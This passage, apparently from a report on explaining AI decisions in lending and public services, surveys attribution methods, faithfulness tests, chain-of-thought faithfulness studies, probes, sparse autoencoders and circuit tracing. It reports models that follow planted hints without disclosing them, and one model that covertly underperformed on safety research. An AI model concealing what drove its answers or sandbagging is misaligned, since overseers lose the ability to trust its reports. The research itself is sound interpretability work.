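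Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They measured agreement between two explanations in several ways:

- the share of the top inputs that both have in common
- the share that also have the same rank, the same sign, or both
- the correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of inputs
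- the share of pairs of inputs that both put in the same order

The choice of measure matters even for the loan model. The narrow and wide LIME explanations have the same top two inputs, income and payment record, but in opposite order. They therefore agree completely on the first measure and not at all on rank.

For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite order for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the importance of regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad across individual pixels was 0.001.

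Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the applicant's payment record, narrow LIME gives +30 and the Shapley value is −12.5, and both are correct. Krishna and colleagues found that gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. The first pair measures the effect of a small change in the input, and the second measures contributions to the output. Yeh and colleagues had already recommended comparing these two kinds of explanation separately.

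Data scientists have no established way to settle such conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare people the confusion, but the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

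### When the tests disagree

The tests also conflict, so they can't identify the best explanation method. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the saliency method that came first on one test often came last on another.

Shanklin and colleagues show how this can happen even without measurement error. Their example model has four yes/no inputs and gives a score of 20 when all four equal 1. Setting a single input to 0 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the input. They compare three explanations, using the top two inputs of each as its rationale.

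| Explanation | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first matches the effects of single changes exactly, but it has the worst sufficiency because inputs 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 without the others. The third has the best comprehensiveness because deleting inputs 3 and 4 leaves that same score of 1.

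Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests share a general idea of faithfulness, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but fill in its details differently. A complete test has to specify three things:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to run through the model.
- **Assessment:** what result counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop in the score or a close match with a predicted change.
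- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results, for example by taking their average or a correlation.

They rewrite eight published tests in this form. ROAR does not fit, because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

On this view, the right test depends on what the explanation is supposed to tell its reader. Somebody has to decide that and justify the three choices accordingly, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for a bank's refusal notices. If a loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused, it makes sense to compare the application with one that just qualifies. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several tests, which helps expose conflicts, but a lender that reports conflicting results still has to say which one matters for the applicant. Suppliers can also manipulate the explanations of their models, so auditors should not rely only on the suppliers' own tests.

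### What attributions cannot reveal

Better testing would not remove every problem, because some questions are beyond the reach of the most popular attribution methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline, as in the efficiency axiom for Shapley values.
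- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to know how a limited change in one input would affect the output, for example whether the score would rise or fall.

Two models can give the same attribution to an input but respond in opposite ways when that input changes. Suppose two lenders score people by income alone, and the baseline is an income of zero. The first lender's score rises steadily from 40 at zero to 60 at $30,000 and keeps rising. The second lender's score rises from 40 at zero to 70 at $20,000, then falls by one point for every further $1,000, so it is also 60 at $30,000. For someone who earns $30,000, income gets an attribution of +20 from both models,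 because completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline score. A raise would improve this person's score with the first lender and worsen it with the second.

The proof extends this trick to models with many inputs. Given any behaviour near the case and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by bending the function further away. This requires two assumptions:

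- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the question covers.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple functions, made of straight-line pieces, outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now take any two possible behaviours near the case, and any rule for choosing between them on the basis of the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance among all models with the second. The theorem states that

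specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

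This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on real models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond to changes in the input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

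Several narrower questions still have reliable answers. If the model is linear, all of these methods describe it correctly. A gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change to the inputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to the loan model, because each input takes only two values and anyone can try every combination.

For larger models, the dependable approach is to skip the attributions and query the model directly. Suppose we want to know whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, and we know that the output never changes faster than L per unit of input. If we try n random values in that range, we will never raise a false alarm, and our chance of detecting a real effect is at least

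1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when inputs can act together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 queries. That is feasible for an auditor with full access to a small model, but it would quickly become impractical for whole images.

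### A faithful account can still be wrong about the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Scientists often train an accurate model of a disease or a market, find out which inputs it relies on, and conclude that those inputs matter in reality. Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion does not follow, however accurate the model or faithful the explanation.

In the X-ray experiment, the saliency maps correctly showed that the networks used the side markers. The markers predicted infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. When the researchers tested the networks on images from new hospitals, performance fell by about half. The maps did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease, and recognising the difference took knowledge of radiology and of the images' sources.

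Testing a model in new hospitals would not always reveal that it relies on posture rather than disease. Suppose that, in every hospital researchers can reach, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A model that relies on posture would then make the same predictions as one that relies on signs of disease, and researchers could not tell them apart by testing further on such data. They would need data in which posture and disease are not linked, for instance from a ward that positions every patient the same way.

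Oh and Jin add that even a model that was right about every possible patient might reach its answers through a process that differs from the disease's actual mechanism. One proposed solution is to build causal knowledge into the model from the start, so that its structure has to match reality. Oh and Jin answer that the explanation then only repeats the causal knowledge that the model's builders supplied.

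This last case mostly concerns scientists, since a hospital that wanted only predictions would be happy with such a model. The first two cases matter to anyone who acts on an explanation. If a lender's model uses the age of the account, "the account is too new" is a faithful reason for a refusal even if new customers are no riskier than others. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses worth investigating, but the lender could not determine from its existing records whether new customers are riskier.

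## When a language model explains its own answer

A language model can give a refused applicant reasons in plain sentences, which no attribution method does. Lenders and public offices may find this convenient, because the system that makes the decision can also draft the letter. But the sentences may not describe how the model reached the decision, and researchers have designed new tests to check whether they do.

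### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Suppose the lender gives the example application to a language model instead of the loan formula. The model may write a chain of thought about the income and the missed payment before refusing the application, or it may refuse first and justify the decision only if asked. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, usually write a reasoning trace and then a shorter answer for the user. That answer often includes reasons of its own.

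A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, using everything it has already written as input. A chain of thought written before a decision can therefore affect it, but a justification written afterwards cannot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model writes its justification by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it made the decision. Somebody who saw only the application and the refusal could write a similar justification.

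*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from research that traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined stored patterns, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with other addition steps. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, the method taught in school.

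A chain of thought can also affect a model's answer and still be a poor description of how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues point out that these models calculate along many paths at once, while a text can follow only one line of argument. Training may widen the gap. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers does little to make it write down anything that doesn't help it reach them. Training on human feedback may also penalise a model for writing that it relied on a stereotype.

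A language model's explanation of its own answer can be less faithful than the post-hoc explanation it might replace. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared the two on deciding whether two records describe the same thing, which public offices do when they merge databases. The models' own explanations were fluent and took much less computation, but the post-hoc methods were substantially more reliable.

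### Adding a hint to the question

In the best-known test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Barez and colleagues describe a subtle version of this design, which Turpin and colleagues used in 2023. Turpin's team arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose whatever was in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

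Anthropic tested reasoning models in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The study added six kinds of hint to questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder GPQA (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of faithfulness.

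Young then ran a similar experiment with 498 questions on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Hints in the text changed the answer to the wrong option they suggested in 10,276 cases. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
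| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more open than smaller ones.

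These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Counting certain key phrases as acknowledgement raised the figure for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3% on the same responses. The rates are therefore better for comparing hints or models within one study than for estimating how often models disclose their reasons in general.

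Young also compared the reasoning traces with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who saw only the answer, as most users do, would have missed most of these mentions.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when no artificial hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for contradictory answers, such as "yes" to whether X is bigger than Y and "yes" to whether Y is bigger than X. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a decision was reversed by a sentence about religion, a detail that could appear in a real application.

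### Editing the reasoning

Other experiments change the chain of thought instead of the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, they concluded that it had not depended on the reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning.

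*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines Lanham and colleagues' finding that faithfulness on this measure rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. A model that can already solve a problem doesn't need to write out the steps, so the test partly measures how easy the question is for that model.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) ran a version of the test on 16 newer models and found similar results. The models classified the sentiment of short texts or solved school mathematics problems, and the test removed one sentence of their reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Some models trained specifically to reason depended on their steps much more.

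An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted step, because it may have reached the same result another way. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write. Deletion tests on images and text have the same problem.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined editing with hints. Let x be the original question and c the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let xₕ be the question with the hint, and cₕ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then averaged over many questions

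Direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning. The indirect effect leaves the hint out but substitutes the reasoning it produced.

Suppose a branch manager's note recommends refusing a loan. Without the note, the model has a 20% probability of refusing. Adding the note but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it raises the probability to 30%. Removing the note but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it gives 60%. The direct effect is therefore 10 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so the note works mostly by changing the model's written reasoning, for example by leading it to write more about the missed payment.

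Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. They conclude that such reasoning can be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it did help produce the answer. This would not reassure the refused applicant, because although the missed payment did lead to the refusal, the model focused on it only because of a note that the explanation leaves out.

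They also found that asking again can bring out the missing reason. One small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped any of the three when the hint was in the metadata. The model they used to detect mentions was unreliable, with a precision of only 36%. They reran their editing tests on cases without any of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

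### Comparing the text with the model's internal state

Researchers can also measure a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from this activity. They compared the probes with another model that read only the text.

On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it, while the text still read as if the answer were undecided. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions the cut was at most 30%, which suggests that more of the reasoning contributed to the answer. The text changed direction almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, so those passages probably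 reflected real changes inside the model.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of the model's answer, at least without further checks. They want an explanation to be logically sound, to have affected the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes. The hint experiments show that chains of thought often leave out some of those causes. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. They still consider chains of thought useful for communication and for finding errors.

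*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. If a model can't do a task without writing, the important steps have to appear on the scratchpad in some form. Anthropic's hints were so simple that models could use them without writing anything down.

METR therefore gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with clues to the answers, some of which took several steps to work out. It counted reasoning as faithful by a relaxed standard if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of using it. A model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" could falsely say that the numbers came from a dream and still meet this standard by showing that it multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning,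 METR found only three that plausibly failed this standard. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were often unfaithful even with hard clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them more open.

The two sides disagree partly about what "faithful" should mean, but they also make different predictions about easy and hard tasks. Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested these predictions on 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, which extended an earlier study of Google's Gemini models. Their simple hints stated a wrong answer, while their complex hints required a calculation. For example, a model might have to number the alphabet from A = 0, add X and D (23 + 3 = 26), and divide by four, leaving a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

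All 11 models chose the wrong option suggested by a simple hint, without disclosing the hint, more often than they chose that option with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hint usually wrote out the calculation. These results support METR's view for hard tasks and Barez and colleagues' warning for easy ones. The experiment cannot show whether models ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them without writing out the calculation or for some other reason.

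Which tasks require written reasoning depends on the model. Dhoot and Hao found that most of the models they tested needed to write out the steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning. For now, models often write the steps down even when they don't need to.

Written reasons can also be useful on easy tasks, even if they are incomplete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees and other people, and asked for a yes/no judgement with reasons. Other models then predicted the judgement for a real profile that differed in one or two respects, with and without seeing the reasons. The measure is

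Gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the reasons and 86% with them, the reasons remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own reasons helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's reasons contain some information about that particular model.

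However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Can training make the reasons more faithful?

Ordinary training may improve the plausibility of a model's explanations more than their faithfulness. People who rate a model's responses can tell whether an explanation is convincing, but they usually can't see what caused the answer. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't solve this problem. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, such training made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement soon levelled off. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a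 similar model that hadn't had this training, and found the same number of undisclosed biases in their loan decisions.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded faithfulness directly. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the model's decision changed. In one example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", and the model's answer about Jordan's motive changes from helping to taking credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if the insertion had changed the decision, and for leaving it out if it had not.

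The measure of success was the correlation between the insertion's influence and the model's mention of it across a whole dataset, so a model that always or never mentions the insertion scores zero. Two models with 8 billion parameters went from near zero to as high as 0.66, and did about as well on question sets they had not trained on. Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. After training on random words, one model became slightly better at disclosing a user's opinion, but the other did not. Training on opinions did not help with random words.

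In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues trained models to predict which insertions would change their decisions. The models learned to do this well, but still rarely mentioned those insertions when they explained a decision. A model that can identify an influence on its decisions may therefore still omit it from its explanations.

So training can raise faithfulness, at least for the kinds of influence it covers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such methods optimise particular proxies for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures. A lender could train a model to disclose the influence of a manager's note and still not know whether it would disclose the influence of an applicant's religion.

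### What an official can infer from written reasons

Many loan and benefit decisions are easy enough for a model to make without writing out any reasoning, so the real grounds need not appear in the text. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, five of the seven models favoured women, but their reasoning rarely cited the applicant's gender. Two of Google's Gemma models approved 3 to 5 percentage points more applications when the English was proficient or the tone formal, also mostly without saying so. A benefit office that used such a model could disadvantage claimants who write poor English, and an official who read the model's reasons would probably not notice.

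Explanations of calculations are more promising. Suppose a benefit starts at €800 a month and falls by 55% of any income above €300. For a claimant who earns €1,240, the model has to subtract €300 to get €940, take 55% of that to get €517, and subtract the result from €800 to reach €283. If the model needs to write these steps down to reach its answer, a mistake in them probably explains a wrong award, and an official can redo the sum either way. The text can still mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that first gives the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change.

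An official can safely treat written reasons as claims to check against the file. If they include a missed payment that never happened, or a reason that the rules don't allow, the office should reconsider the decision, whether or not that reason caused it. But the official cannot conclude that a factor played no part just because the written reasons omit it. If the supplier provides the full reasoning trace, it is worth reading as well as the final answer, because many hints in Young's experiment appeared only in the trace.

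To find out whether a factor matters, the office has to change it and run the model again. For one claimant, it has to run each version several times, and finding a bias of a few percentage points can take thousands of applications. The test also covers only the factors that a person or another model suggests.

For decisions that follow fixed rules, the office could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to translate the case into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. Young describes such a method, Faithful CoT, and notes that it doesn't work for open-ended questions. The program shows exactly how the award follows from the recorded facts, but an official still has to check that the model read the claimant's documents correctly.

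## Explaining large neural networks from the inside

The reasons a language model gives for an answer can leave out what determined it. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can record every number it computes, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability tries to do this by reverse engineering models that have already been trained. Some developers instead train a model from the start so that part of its computation uses concepts that people have named.

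### Looking for concepts in the numbers

For each word or word fragment, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small public model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and words with high scores are likely to come next.

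One of these numbers alone usually tells us little, because it may respond to several unrelated things. Most researchers instead look for directions, which are fixed mixtures of the numbers. A hidden state that points further in a "missed payment" direction would contain more of that concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the field's core hypotheses. Another is that networks store more concepts than they have numbers, so the directions overlap.

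A probe looks for one concept at a time. The researcher collects hidden states from texts with and without the concept and fits

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the hidden state, w is the direction that best separates the two groups, b is a constant and p is the probability that the concept is present.

Probes need little computing power and are often very accurate. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards, but a probe on its hidden states ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model contains far more knowledge than it uses. The way they assembled the cases may explain part of the 98%. Physicians wrote 132 of the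 144 hazardous cases, while most of the harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only this difference would score about 83%.

An accurate probe shows only that a hidden state contains some information, not that the model uses it. In the lender's records, the age of the account always matches the payment record. A probe could therefore predict account age perfectly from any hidden state that contained the payment record, even if the model ignored account age.

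Probes also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches without labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ, which is never negative, is the activity of that feature. Training chooses both to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding the hidden state. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero.

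Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for income, (0, 1) for loans and (0.6, 0.8) for missed payments. The hidden state (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 units of income plus 1.6 units of loans, or 2 units of missed payments. Both descriptions are exact, but the activities add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the second has a lower penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty also shrinks the missed-payments activity from 2 to 1.95. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presents a version that reduces this shrinkage.

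Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. By 2024, Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But the training loss rewards a short description of the hidden state, regardless of how later layers use that state. In the example, those layers might respond to income and loans separately and never treat them as a missed payment.

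### Changing the numbers and tracing an answer

Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature partway through the calculation and observing the output. They can set the feature to zero, copy its value from a run on another text, or add more of its direction to the hidden state, a method called steering. As with changes to the inputs, the result depends on what researchers change the feature to. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other texts led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

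An attribution graph follows one answer through many features at once. Researchers build it in five steps:

1. Train transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate the blocks where the model processes each word separately.
2. Run the prompt with the transcoders in place, and add error terms so that every layer's output matches the original model's.
3. Hold fixed the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between words, along with the model's rescaling steps. The connections between features are then linear.
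4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Discard weak links, group related features and name the groups.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the contribution of a source s to a target t as

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. The contributions that reach a feature add up exactly to its total input. The graphs are large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features and then prunes further.

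The sums in an attribution graph are exact only for the prompt it was built from, and part of each sum may come from error terms that nobody can interpret. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also cannot show why the model moved information from one word to another.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

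Lindsey and colleagues then tested the two-step route by replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the Texas features affected the answer. Other researchers later found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate steps in answering the same kind of question, and steering those neurons also changed the output.

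Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful graph captured only part of the model's calculation. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and a loan file can run to thousands.

Software now does some of this work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the features in a graph and automatically describes each group, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training transcoders and building graphs. Automatic descriptions can be as wrong as human ones, so someone still has to test them with interventions.

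### Disappointing results for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to compare with an autoencoder's features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked whether the features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test requests came with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) of kinds that were absent from the training examples.

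Ordinary probes did almost perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new test. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's rebuilt hidden states instead of the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

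The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Their features had helped the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which it then removed. If those differences had remained, the ordinary probes might have learned them and done worse on new data.

Later tests have also been discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard measures. A good score on those measures is therefore weak evidence that the features reflect what the model learned. Some saliency maps had a similar problem, as they hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. Training the same autoencoder from a different random start can also produce a different set of features.

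Finding information inside a model is easier than getting the model to act on it. Basu and colleagues tried to use internal features to correct Qwen's mistakes. Boosting the 20 autoencoder features most associated with hazards corrected none of the 79 hazards the model had missed. This was a weak test of the method, because they had trained the autoencoder on text from just 400 cases and it used about 1,455 features at a time, so it was not very sparse. Steering along the average difference between detected and missed hazards worked better. At high strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections.

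### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of components inside a network that can produce a given behaviour. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each check whether an applicant has both a steady income and a clean record, and the network approves the applicant if either neuron is active. If we keep only A or only B, every decision stays the same, so each neuron is a complete explanation by the usual test. But removing either one alone also changes nothing, which makes that neuron look irrelevant.

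Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained networks on simple logical rules. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The Rashomon effect therefore has a counterpart inside a single model.

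The same problem appears in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because close cases are often the most worth contesting.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the use of such explanations in firms' statements to regulators. It varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that the evidence did not hold up when those choices changed. The resulting circuits were also not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. A supplier could therefore choose the analysis that gave the most convenient circuit, much as a lender can choose among counterfactuals.

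Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, still list evaluation, incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. In its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI described a model that did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

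### Concept bottlenecks

Concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to predict the outcome, let people correct a prediction by hand. Suppose a network reads the example applicant's bank statements, estimates I (steady income) and P (no missed payments), and then applies the loan formula. It estimates I = 1 and P = 0, which gives 60. If an official finds that the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, they can set P to 1, and the formula gives 90. Nobody has to search for where the network represents missed payments, because it was trained to do so in a known place.

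Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the outcomes, and minimises

error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts

The names can still be misleading. The network's estimates are usually decimals, so it might learn to output P = 0.10 for people from one neighbourhood and P = 0.12 for people from another. The final score would then depend on the neighbourhood, although only payments appear in the explanation. Researchers call this concept leakage.

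A loan model might need only a few concepts, but a language model needs concepts for most of what people write about, and nobody can list them all in advance.

### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. Guide Labs announced the release in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues described the model fully in August in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They built the model at Guide Labs, which offers it to users through a product called Clarity, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

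To build a list of concepts, the team first split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used another language model to tag each one, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, 38% of them in science and 8% in medicine. A classifier then labelled the passages in the training text.

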